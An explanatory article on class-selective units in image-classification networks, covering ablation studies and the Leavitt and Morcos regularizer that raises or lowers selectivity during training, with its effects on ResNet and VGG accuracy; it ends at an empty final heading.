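# Training neural networks to have more or less class-selective units: effects on accuracy and robustness

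## What is class selectivity, and why change it during training?

A unit in an image-classification network is class-selective when it responds much more strongly to images of one class than to images of the others. Ordinary training produces many such units, and researchers have often used them to explain how a network works. To test whether networks need them, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training procedure to make units more selective in some networks and less selective in others, then compared how well the networks performed. Their experiment followed several years of disagreement about what selective units do in trained networks.

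### Units and the "cat neuron"

The networks studied are mostly convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. A rectified linear function (ReLU) then usually sets the negative values to zero. A unit, or neuron, is one whole feature map, and its activation for an image is the average over all positions in the map. Some of the studies below use fully connected layers, which have no positions, so a unit there is a single number.

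The final layer gives a score for each class. During training, a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct labels, and an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights (the numbers that make up the filters) to reduce the loss. The usual loss depends only on the final scores, not on what units in the middle of the network respond to, so any selectivity in those units is a by-product of training.

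The standard example of a class-selective unit is the "cat neuron", a unit in a middle layer that activates only for pictures of cats. In an early case, Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabelled images from the Internet and found that it had become sensitive to cat faces, as well as to human faces and bodies (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) contrasts the cat neuron with a "confusing neuron", which activates for an apparently random assortment of pictures.

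Most real units lie somewhere between the two. The usual measure, the class selectivity index, compares a unit's average response to its strongest class with its average response to the rest, and runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (responds to one class only). Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a unit with a little information about every class will score low, so a low score does not make a unit uninformative. A unit may also respond very specifically to a feature that isn't a class, such as wheels, and still be active for a dozen classes of vehicle.

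### Deleting units from finished networks

Even if a neuron responds mainly to cats, the network may not rely on it to recognize cats. Researchers test this with ablation, an adaptation of the lesion experiment from neuroscience. They set the unit's output to zero, usually in a trained network, and see what the network can no longer do.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. They compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss when it was ablated. A positive correlation would suggest that the network relied more on its selective units. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network and negative (−0.428) in the CIFAR-10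 network, where ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers a unit's selectivity was unrelated to its importance.

The same paper also reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalization, a common step that rescales each unit's activations during training, had much less selective units than networks trained without it. Yet their units carried more information about class, and the networks were more robust when the experimenters removed many units at once. Because batch normalization is so successful, Morcos and colleagues suggested that very selective units might even be harmful. This remains only a possibility, because batch normalization changes much more than selectivity.

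Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides the effect. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and then removed single units. One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. Removing more selective units generally did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to whichever class was worst affected.

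Removing a unit improved accuracy on a few unrelated classes, and Leavitt and Morcos later described such gains as compensating for the losses. But Zhou and colleagues report only slight gains. Overall accuracy changed little largely because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only about 0.06 points.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much each one mattered for telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy on this two-way task from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but reduced overall accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is good evidence that some units are specialized, but weaker evidence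 that they are class-selective, because snow and trees occur in many scenes and the study ranked units by measured importance, not selectivity.

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) studied two fully connected layers near the output of AlexNet and of VGG-19, another image classifier. They deleted the 4,096 units in each layer one at a time. In the earlier layer, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19; in the later layer, it was around −0.1. Deleting some highly selective units lowered the loss. They examined 597 such units in AlexNet by category and found that deleting one made the network worse on the unit's own category and better on the others. When they deleted units in bulk and varied the mix of those that remained, networks with both selective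 and non-selective units did best.

These numbers call for some caution because a typical single deletion changed the loss by about 0.05%, and the test set held only the five best-recognized images of each category. "Non-selective" is also a relative term, since half of the units in the AlexNet layer had an index of 0.90 or more. The negative correlation appeared in late layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found none. Kanda and colleagues suggested that differences in architecture or training may explain the discrepancy.

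How important selective units appear also depends on which units are compared. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained dozens of copies of small fully connected networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They then removed neurons cumulatively, in order of how selective or how informative about class they were. When they ranked all the neurons of a network together, a high rank did not reliably indicate importance, in line with Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective neurons from networks with ReLU generally did more harm than removing the least selective.

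They explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Neurons in early layers have low selectivity, but all later layers depend on the general features they supply. Neurons in late layers have high selectivity, and many duplicate one another, so the network can do without many of them. A ranking across layers therefore mainly reflects depth. This probably does not fully explain the earlier result. The layer-by-layer relation was weak in networks with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. They had also examined layers separately and did not find that selective units mattered more.

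Selectivity may also be only part of what makes a unit important. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity for a target class and by average activation, then removed one group at a time in four well-known image classifiers. Removing the units that were both highly selective and highly active pushed the correct class furthest down the network's ranked list of guesses. In one AlexNet layer, "bookcase" dropped by nearly 300 places. Removing selective units with weak activations made little difference, so a study that sorts units by selectivity alone averages strong effects with weak ones.

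The class-by-class pattern also appears in audio. In an audio model, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026, *What Do Neurons Listen To?*) silenced 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech. Accuracy on those two emotions fell, while accuracy on the others changed little. Silencing 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop.

### What ablation cannot settle

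Suppose two neurons always give the same output and both separate the classes well. Removing either one has no effect, because the other still supplies the information, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that the information is unimportant. Amjad and colleagues give this example and found evidence of such redundancy in their own networks. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise attributes a network's resistance to damage to features that several units represent.

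The problem is more complicated in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes self-repair, in which later components change their output after a component is removed and partly restore the behaviour, so the measured effect understates what the removed component did. Other components matter only after the main ones are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish these dormant backups from components that do nothing. It therefore ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows once the main set is removed.

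Removing units in groups reduces the redundancy problem, but not the other problem Leavitt and Morcos raise, which is that the network's remaining weights were learned with the removed units present. When removing the bed unit makes AlexNet worse at recognizing youth hostels, it shows that this particular AlexNet passes information about beds through that unit. A different network might spread the same information over fifty units, none of them selective, and recognize youth hostels just as well. Ablation can't test this possibility, or whether more selectivity than usual would help, because it only removes units from a network that has already been trained. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) documents that selectivity changes considerably over the first epochs (passes through the training data), so the timing of the experiment may also matter.

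Before 2020, researchers had altered selectivity during training only indirectly. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout, which switches off random units during training, to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Class information spread out over the units of that layer, and accuracy was 2% lower. Single units in the layer below also became more important to particular classes, apparently to compensate. Because all of this changed at once, it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from lower selectivity.

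### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, has relied too much on intuition and too little on claims that could be shown to be false. They see the attention to selective units as one symptom of this problem. A vivid picture of what activates a neuron can make people feel they understand it, whether or not the neuron matters to the network. Their other example is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map even after researchers replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones.

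Leavitt and Morcos propose stating hypotheses that name an experiment and its expected outcome. The claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function cannot be falsified, because nobody has said what a foundation is. The claim that such neurons should exist if selectivity is important is testable, but confirming it shows little, since they might exist for some other reason. A strong hypothesis predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival prediction, that removing a direction made up of several units will do more damage. This example relies on removing neurons, or ablation, although Leavitt and Morcos say in the same paper that ablation cannot establish whether networks need to learn class selectivity. They give this limitation as their reason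 for intervening in training.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the demand for falsifiable claims in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, and add that findings should also be reproducible and should predict behaviour in advance. They think methods that intervene on a network come closer to this standard than heat maps do, but they object that one intervention often alters several behaviours, that it works on some inputs and not on others, and that rival explanations can fit the same result. None of the four families of method they rate meets all three requirements, and explanations based on attention weights meet none.

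If a network needs class-selective units to classify well, its accuracy should fall when training reduces selectivity. If more selectivity makes a network a better classifier, accuracy should rise when training increases it. Testing either prediction requires a training procedure that changes selectivity directly.

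## How does the selectivity regularizer work?

Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity by adding a measure of it to the training loss. The measure had to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how it would change if a weight changed slightly. They used the class selectivity index (SI), which Morcos and colleagues had adapted from neuroscience.

### The index for one unit

To calculate the index, an experimenter shows the network many labelled images and records the unit's activation for each one, after the ReLU. Averaging the activations within each class gives the unit's class-conditional means. Let a be the largest of these means and b the average of all the others. Then

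SI = (a − b) / (a + b + ε)

where ε is a tiny number, 10⁻⁷ in these experiments, that prevents division by zero when a unit is dead (outputs zero for every input). The index stays between 0 and 1 because ReLU outputs are never negative. A dead unit scores 0, the same as a unit that responds equally to everything.

Suppose a network has four classes (cats, dogs, cars and trucks) and one of its units has class means of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The largest mean, a, is 6 and the average of the rest, b, is 1.33, so the selectivity index (SI) is (a − b) / (a + b) = 4.67 / 7.33, or about 0.64. The index can be converted back into a ratio with a/b = (1 + SI) / (1 − SI). This unit responds 4.5 times as strongly to cats as to the average of the other classes.

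Leavitt and Morcos did much of their work with ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. After ordinary training, the network's units had a mean selectivity index of 0.35. A unit with that score responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the average of the others, so it is far from being a detector for a single class.

Leavitt and Morcos ruled out precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to a single class, because it isn't differentiable. They also ruled out measures of selectivity that compare a unit's activity with the accuracy of the network's output, because those measures already include accuracy and the experiment tests how selectivity affects accuracy.

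### What a high or low index can hide

Suppose another unit has a mean of 5 for cats and for dogs, and 0 for cars and for trucks. a is 5 and b is 1.67 (the average of 5, 0 and 0), which gives an index of 0.5. This is lower than the 0.64 of the cat-preferring unit, although the new unit separates animals from vehicles perfectly.

A second unit might respond with 5 to cats and cars and with 0 to dogs and trucks. Its index is also 0.5. Together, this unit and the animal unit identify all four classes. Both are active for a cat, only the animal unit for a dog, only the second unit for a car, and neither for a truck. In principle, eight on-off units could distinguish 200 classes in the same way, because they have 256 possible patterns. If each unit responds to half of the classes, its index is only about 0.34. A network with low mean class selectivity may therefore still have all the class information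 it needs, spread over combinations of units.

When there are many classes, a high index is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one of them. The four-class example exaggerates how much the index falls when a unit responds to more than one class. If a unit responds equally to m out of C classes and not at all to the rest, its index is (C − m) / (C + m − 2). For a unit that responds to two classes, this is 0.5 when there are four classes, 0.8 when there are ten and 0.99 when there are 200. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a unit that responded equally to cats and dogs would therefore have almost the same index as one that responded only to cats. A wheel detector that responded equally to a dozen kinds of vehicle would still score 0.90.

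*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines a different index that avoids this ambiguity. The index takes the images that activate a neuron most, weights each image's class label by activation strength, and produces a list of the classes the neuron is selective for, along with a score. For the animal unit, the list would contain both cats and dogs.

The SI also uses only averages, so it doesn't measure how much a unit's response varies within a class. The unit with means of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has an index of 0.64 whether its response to cats is always close to 6 or ranges from 0 to 15, although its output is a much better guide to whether the image shows a cat in the first case. A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), accounts for this variation by dividing a − b by the typical spread of the responses. The example unit has a d′ of 4.7 if the spread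 is 1 and 0.9 if it is 5. Leavitt and Morcos compared the two measures across units and found rank correlations of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20, a smaller network that they trained on CIFAR-10. In these networks, at least, ignoring the spread seldom changes which units count as selective.

The most important limitation is probably that the index measures selectivity only for class labels. For example, a unit might respond only to vertical edges. Cats, dogs, cars and trucks all have vertical edges, so the unit's class means might be 3.2, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.8. Its index would then be about 0.04, even though the unit is sharply tuned.

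Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita, *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, which examined how strongly units prefer edges at a particular angle. Networks with more orientation-selective units tended to generalize better, and ablating the most orientation-selective units lowered accuracy more than ablating the least selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos point out that orientation is a concrete property of the image, whereas a class such as "cat" is an abstract category. Ukita's result could therefore be right even if networks don't need class-selective units.

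Viewpoint is another example. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) studies networks that must recognize both an object's category and the angle from which it is seen. The paper scores each neuron on selectivity for one of these properties and invariance to the other, then takes the geometric mean of the two scores. A neuron that responds to every car model seen from the left would score well as a viewpoint neuron, but its class selectivity index would be close to 0 if the dataset showed all models equally often from all sides.

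### From the index to the loss

The regularizer needs one number for the whole network. Leavitt and Morcos first average the index over the units in each layer, and then average the layer values:

S = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Uₗ) Σᵤ SIᵤ

Here L is the number of layers, Uₗ is the number of units in layer l, and S is the mean class selectivity. The regularizer averages within each layer before averaging across layers because later layers usually have more units. Suppose a network has one layer of 64 units with an average index of 0.1 and another of 512 units with an average of 0.5. A simple average over all 576 units would be 0.46, which mostly reflects the larger layer, while averaging by layer gives 0.3. Each unit in the 64-unit layer also carries eight times as much weight in S as a unit in the 512-unit layer, so during training the regularizer acts more strongly on individual units in narrow layers.

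The full loss is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ − alpha × S

The sum is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For each class k, pₖ is the probability the network assigns to it, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Only the correct class contributes to the sum, so the cross-entropy is small when the network assigns that class a high probability. The remaining term, −alpha × S, is the selectivity regularizer.

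The experimenter chooses alpha, the regularization scale, before training. The loss subtracts alpha times S, so a negative alpha penalizes selectivity. For example, if the cross-entropy is 2.0 and S is 0.35, an alpha of −1 gives a loss of 2.35, which the optimizer can reduce by making units less selective. An alpha of +1 gives a loss of 1.65, which the optimizer can reduce further by making units more selective. With an alpha of 0, the network trains as usual.

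Leavitt and Morcos apply the regularizer to the hidden layers but not the output layer. An output unit for "cat" should respond to cats and not to other classes, so penalizing its selectivity would work against the cross-entropy loss. Excluding the output layer lets them test whether a network can produce class-selective outputs from hidden units that aren't class-selective.

Comparing the penalty with the cross-entropy loss shows how strong a given alpha is. A network that assigns equal probability to 200 classes has a cross-entropy of log 200, or about 5.3. S can't exceed 1, so at an alpha of −1 the penalty can't exceed 1. At the usual selectivity of 0.35, it adds 0.35 to the loss, about 7% of the cross-entropy at chance. At an alpha of −100, the most extreme value that Leavitt and Morcos tried, the same selectivity would add 35, far more than the cross-entropy.

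This comparison is only a rough guide, because the optimizer responds to the slope of each term, not its size. The same alpha also counts for more as the cross-entropy falls during training, and its effect differs between networks. An alpha of −1 lowered mean class selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 in ResNet18, but from 0.22 to 0.07 in ResNet20. Part of the reason may be that ResNet20 was trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the cross-entropy starts at about 2.3 and competes less with the penalty. It therefore makes more sense to compare networks by their final selectivity than by alpha.

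### How the penalty changes a unit

The slope of the index shows what the optimizer will do. Leaving out the tiny ε, the quotient rule gives

dSI/da = ((a + b) − (a − b)) / (a + b)² = 2b / (a + b)²

dSI/db = (−(a + b) − (a − b)) / (a + b)² = −2a / (a + b)²

The index therefore rises with the top mean, a, and falls with the average of the other means, b. For the unit with means of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the slopes are 0.05 for a and −0.22 for b. Whenever a is larger than b, the index is more sensitive to b by a factor of a/b, which is 4.5 here. But b is an average over three classes, so the slope for each of those classes is only a third of the slope for b.

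With a negative alpha, the optimizer weakens the unit's response to images of its top class and strengthens its response to all other images. With a positive alpha it does the reverse. As b approaches zero, so does the slope for a, and a stronger response to the top class no longer makes the unit more selective. The unit can then become more selective only by losing what is left of its response to other classes.

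The limitations of the index also affect training. The animal unit, for example, has means of 5, 5, 0 and 0. Its two largest means are tied, so the calculation has to treat one of them, say cats, as the top class. The index then has a slope of +0.075 for cats and −0.075 for dogs. Under a positive alpha, the optimizer pushes the response to cats up and the response to dogs down, which starts to turn a useful animal detector into a cat detector. With 200 classes, the push would be far weaker, about 0.002 in each direction, because the unit's index would already be 0.99.

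Rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change its SI. If every activation doubles, a and b both double, and the factor of two cancels. A network can double a unit's output, halve the next layer's weights on it, and still compute the same function. If the SI depended on scale, the optimizer could therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking activations without changing what any unit distinguishes. To change the SI, the optimizer has to change the ratio of a to b, although it can also do that by adding a constant to all of a unit's activations.

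### Estimating selectivity from a small batch

The class means in the formula are averages over many images, but each training step uses a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. Leavitt and Morcos recalculate the index from each minibatch during training. The selectivity values they report come from the whole test set.

The minibatch estimate is less reliable when there are fewer images per class. ResNet18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet with batches of 4,096 images, or about 20 for each of the 200 classes. ResNet50, a larger network, had batches of 1,400 on the same data, or 7 per class. On CIFAR-10 the batches held 256 images, or about 26 per class. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* later applied the regularizer to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, also with batches of 256. A typical batch of that size has no images from about 774 of the classes,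 one image from 198, and two or more from only 28.

With so few images, each class mean partly reflects chance, and the index uses the largest mean. Some class will have the largest mean even if the unit has no real preference, so the estimate is too high on average. The table illustrates the size of this bias. Its last two columns are calculated from the batch sizes and are not published results. They are for an imaginary unit that responds equally to all classes, so its true index is 0, and whose activation varies from image to image with a standard deviation of half its mean. The calculation assumes normally distributed activations and, except for ImageNet, equal numbers of images per class.

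| Network and dataset | Batch size | Classes | Images per class | Average index in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 10 | 26 | 0.08 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 4,096 | 200 | 20 | 0.13 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | 1,400 | 200 | 7 | 0.21 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 256 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.4 |

The ImageNet figure leaves missing classes out of the average. If they counted as zeros, it would be about 0.8. Real activations are more skewed than this model assumes, so the exact values are unreliable, but the direction of the error is certain. The bias is worst for unselective units. When a unit strongly prefers one class, that class usually has the largest mean in the batch too, so the estimate is roughly right.

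Measuring selectivity on a test set reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the hypothetical unit would score only about 0.01. It would score about 0.09 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 50 per class. Very low selectivity values reported for Tiny ImageNet may therefore be somewhat too high.

Over thousands of training steps, the random errors largely cancel out, but the bias remains and may change what the regularizer does. With a negative alpha, the optimizer can lower the batch estimate as intended, by making a unit's responses to different classes more similar. It can also lower the estimate by making the unit's responses to all images more similar, regardless of class, because that shrinks the chance differences between class means. The regularizer would then also penalize the edge detector with a true index of 0.04, even though its tuning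 has almost nothing to do with class. It isn't clear how much of the regularizer's effect comes from this, but it should matter least for CIFAR-10 and most for ImageNet, where most "class means" in a batch are the activation for a single image.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so matching the 20 images per class used in the ResNet18 experiments would take batches of about 20,000. Keeping a running average of class means over many batches might take less computation. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe scaling the regularizer to datasets with many classes as an open problem. The later ImageNet study did lower selectivity with batches of 256, as measured on 50,000 validation images. However, with batches that small, the regularizer penalizes differences between individual images as much as differences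 between classes.

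## What happens to accuracy when selectivity is lowered?

Moderate penalties on selectivity made one network about two percentage points more accurate and reduced the accuracy of the others little or not at all. Only strong penalties caused large losses of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos had considered three possible outcomes. Accuracy would fall if networks needed selective units, rise if the negative correlation that earlier studies had found between selectivity and generalization was causal, and stay the same if selectivity was only a by-product of training.

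### The networks and the tests

The main experiments used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. VGG16 is an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. All three networks used batch normalization and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so the selectivity penalty was added to training that already included some regularization.

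For each value of alpha, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of the network from different random seeds. Accuracy varies between epochs, so they kept the weights from the epoch that did best on a validation set and measured accuracy on separate test images. The Tiny ImageNet split had 450 training images per class and 10,000 test images in total.

They compared each alpha with ordinary training by t-test and applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison when there are many of them. The correction reduces the risk of mistaking luck for a gain, but it also makes the test miss more small losses. Accuracy may therefore have dropped slightly even where they report no significant drop.

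### ResNet18 improves, then declines

Without the regularizer, ResNet18 classified 51.57% of the test images correctly, with a mean class selectivity of 0.35. Accuracy rose as alpha became more negative and peaked at 53.60% at an alpha of −1, where selectivity was 0.22. That is about 200 more correct answers on 10,000 images, or 4% fewer errors. The peak is slightly inflated because it is the best of many settings on the test set. But every alpha tested from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a significant improvement, and the 95% confidence intervals (±0.18 for the baseline and ±0.13 for the peak) are far narrower than the gap.

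At an alpha of −3, selectivity had fallen to 0.12 and accuracy was back to about the baseline. A unit with that selectivity responds only 1.27 times as strongly to its top class as to the average of the others, versus about twice as strongly in the ordinary network. Judging by the spread between seeds, a loss of less than a third of a point would probably not have been detectable. As alpha was lowered past −3.5, where selectivity was 0.10, accuracy fell further and further.

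The cause of that decline is unclear. Much of the remaining selectivity of 0.10 may be noise, since by the earlier estimate even a completely unselective unit would score about 0.09 on these test images. If so, ResNet18 could do without nearly all of its class selectivity, and the later drop in accuracy may come from a penalty so strong that it interferes with learning in other ways.

ResNet50, trained on the same images, gained about one point of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos trained only five copies per setting and stopped at an alpha of −1, so this result is better evidence that accuracy rises than of how much it rises.

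### No gain on CIFAR-10

Neither CIFAR-10 network improved. The table gives the main results, with ratios calculated from the index for a unit at the mean.

| Network | Mean class selectivity | Response to top class, relative to the others | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | 1.56 | (baseline) |
| ResNet20 | about 0.09 | 1.20 | no significant change |
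| ResNet20 | 0.07 | 1.15 | first significant loss |
| ResNet20 | about 0.01 | 1.02 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 2.08 | (baseline) |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.03 | 1.06 | about 1 point lower |

ResNet20's selectivity fell to 0.07 at an alpha of −1. Leavitt and Morcos infer that the network ordinarily learns more than three times as much selectivity as it needs for maximum accuracy. This is slightly overstated, because accuracy had already fallen significantly by that point (p = 0.03). Their abstract gives a safer figure, a 2.5-fold reduction in selectivity with no detectable loss of accuracy. Accuracy did not drop drastically until alpha reached −30, where selectivity was 0.003.

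VGG16 lost a little accuracy even at the weakest penalty, an alpha of −0.1 (p = 0.004). The heading's claim that accuracy is "improved or unaffected" by reducing selectivity is therefore not quite right for this network, although the losses are small for such large cuts in selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that VGG16 may differ from ResNet20 because it is naturally more selective. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet18 also started at a selectivity of 0.35 and its accuracy improved.

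The regularizer can also slow training. Without it, ResNet20 took a median of 45 epochs to reach 95% of its maximum test accuracy, and alphas between −2 and 0.7 made no clear difference. ResNet18 took 35 epochs without it, but up to 51 with alphas between −2 and 1, which include both penalties and rewards for selectivity. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, dropped tenfold at epochs 35 and 50 in those runs. Accuracy often jumps after such a drop, so the slower networks may have needed the second drop to reach the 95% mark. Outside these alpha ranges, training took more than 1.5 times as long as usual or varied widely between runs.

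### Where selectivity matters least

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the regularizer to only the first three layers or only the last three. In ResNet18, lowering selectivity in the first three layers improved accuracy, though by less than the two points gained from regularizing every layer. Lowering it in the last three improved accuracy by less than half a point at the best setting, an alpha of −0.2, and gave no improvement at −0.4. In ResNet20, regularizing the first three layers had little or no effect on accuracy, and regularizing the last three reduced it.

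They conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. This makes sense because the last layers feed an output that has to separate the classes, while early layers supply general features.

But removing nearly all selectivity from the early layers is a much smaller change than removing it from the late ones. In ordinary training, mean selectivity is roughly 0.4 in the last three layers of both networks. In the first three, it is only about 0.25 in ResNet18 and 0.13 in ResNet20. A fairer test would lower selectivity by the same amount in both groups of layers and compare accuracy.

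Alpha is not a reliable measure of the regularizer's strength here either. The regularizer averages selectivity over layers, and Leavitt and Morcos don't state whether the restricted version averaged over three layers or all of them. If it was three, each of those layers would count almost six times as much as it does among ResNet18's 17. An alpha of −0.2 on the last three layers would then regularize each of them about as strongly as an alpha of −1.1 on the whole network, which is close to the best setting for the whole network. The narrow range of helpful alphas in the late layers may therefore be partly due to averaging over fewer layers.

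### Is the two-point gain about selectivity?

Many additions to training, such as weight decay and dropout, improve test accuracy by making it harder for a network to fit peculiarities of its training images. The selectivity penalty might have helped ResNet18 in the same general way, in which case we could learn little about class selectivity from the gain.

There is some reason to suspect this. The gain appeared only on Tiny ImageNet, where the networks trained on 450 images per class. CIFAR-10 provided 4,500 per class, so an extra regularizer had less room to improve accuracy. ResNet18's training settings may also not have been optimal. It used batches of 4,096 images with a learning rate of 0.1, which is more often used with batches of about 256. A common rule of thumb raises the rate in proportion to the batch size, which would give 1.6 here. Networks trained with large batches and low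 learning rates often generalize less well, so another regularizer might have helped this baseline too.

VGG16 is evidence against the overfitting explanation. It has around 15 million weights and was trained on only 45,000 images, so it could easily have overfit, yet the penalty did not improve its accuracy. The datasets also differ in their number of classes and in how well a minibatch estimates the selectivity index. Since no network was trained on both datasets, the results can't separate these explanations.

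In another experiment, Leavitt and Morcos replaced the selectivity index in the loss with d′, which takes the spread of a unit's responses into account. Lowering d′ had only modest effects on accuracy, and it produced no gain in ResNet18. This suggests that restraining the hidden units in just any way is not enough to improve accuracy. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the view that weaker class preferences are good in themselves, because d′ and the selectivity index rank ResNet18's units in much the same order.

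A network can satisfy the two penalties in different ways. Adding 10 to all activations of the unit with class means of 6, 2, 1 and 1 lowers its selectivity index from 0.64 to 0.17 but leaves its d′ unchanged, because neither the difference between the means nor the spread changes. A network can lower d′ by making a unit's responses within a class more variable, which seems unlikely to help classification.

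ResNet18 may therefore have lowered its index just by adding a constant to its units' activations, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation. Adding a constant wouldn't change a unit's precision, which depends only on which images activate it most. Yet Leavitt and Morcos found that precision fell along with the index in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. Mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, also fell in both. So the units had become less informative about class, whatever the reason for the gain in accuracy.

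To help explain the two-point gain in accuracy, one could first tune the ordinary network's learning rate, weight decay and other regularization for the best validation accuracy, then add the selectivity penalty. If the gain disappeared, ordinary regularization can probably provide the same benefit as the penalty.

The other comparison would give the regularizer randomly assigned class labels while the cross-entropy kept the true ones. The penalty would still discourage units from responding differently to different groups of images, but those groups would not correspond to real classes such as cats or trucks. A similar gain in accuracy would count strongly against selectivity as the cause, while no gain would suggest that the true classes matter. Leavitt and Morcos ran neither comparison. They also report test accuracy without training accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the penalty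 narrowed the gap between them.

### What "not strictly necessary" covers

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is "not strictly necessary" for a network to function. This conclusion requires only that a network can do well with much less selectivity than usual, whatever the cause of ResNet18's gain.

ResNet20 still classified nearly nine in ten images correctly with almost no measurable class selectivity in its hidden layers, so a network can recognize classes without hidden units devoted to them. Keeping its usual accuracy is more demanding. ResNet18 kept its accuracy after a threefold cut in selectivity and ResNet20 after a 2.5-fold cut, but VGG16 fell slightly short.

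The published figures are averages, however, so a minority of units could still have been highly selective. When ResNet20's mean index was 0.09, up to 18% of its units (counting each layer equally) could have had an index of 0.5 or more. With a mean of 0.01, at most about 2% could. The network may therefore still have relied on a minority of selective units after the reduction to 0.09, which did not lower accuracy. The reduction to 0.01, which nearly rules out such a minority, lowered accuracy by about two points. A histogram of the index across individual units would show whether any highly selective units remained.

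The claim also concerns only hidden layers, and information about class still has to reach the output. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this information may lie in how units vary together. Suppose two units are both active for about half of cat pictures and both quiet for the rest, while for dog pictures exactly one is active, each unit about half the time. Each unit then has the same average activity for cats and dogs, so neither alone indicates which animal is present, but a later layer that receives both can tell them apart. Neuroscientists have found that correlated activity can help in decoding information from the brain, but these experiments don't establish that the regularized networks work this way. Selectivity might also survive in weighted combinations of units, which has to be checked separately.

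Finally, the claim is only about selectivity for class labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites the accuracy results in arguing that networks probably don't store human concepts in single units. The results support that argument better for some concepts than for others. The penalty would have acted on a wheel detector, which scores high on the index when there are 200 classes, but it would have put little pressure on a detector for vertical edges or the colour red.

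### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

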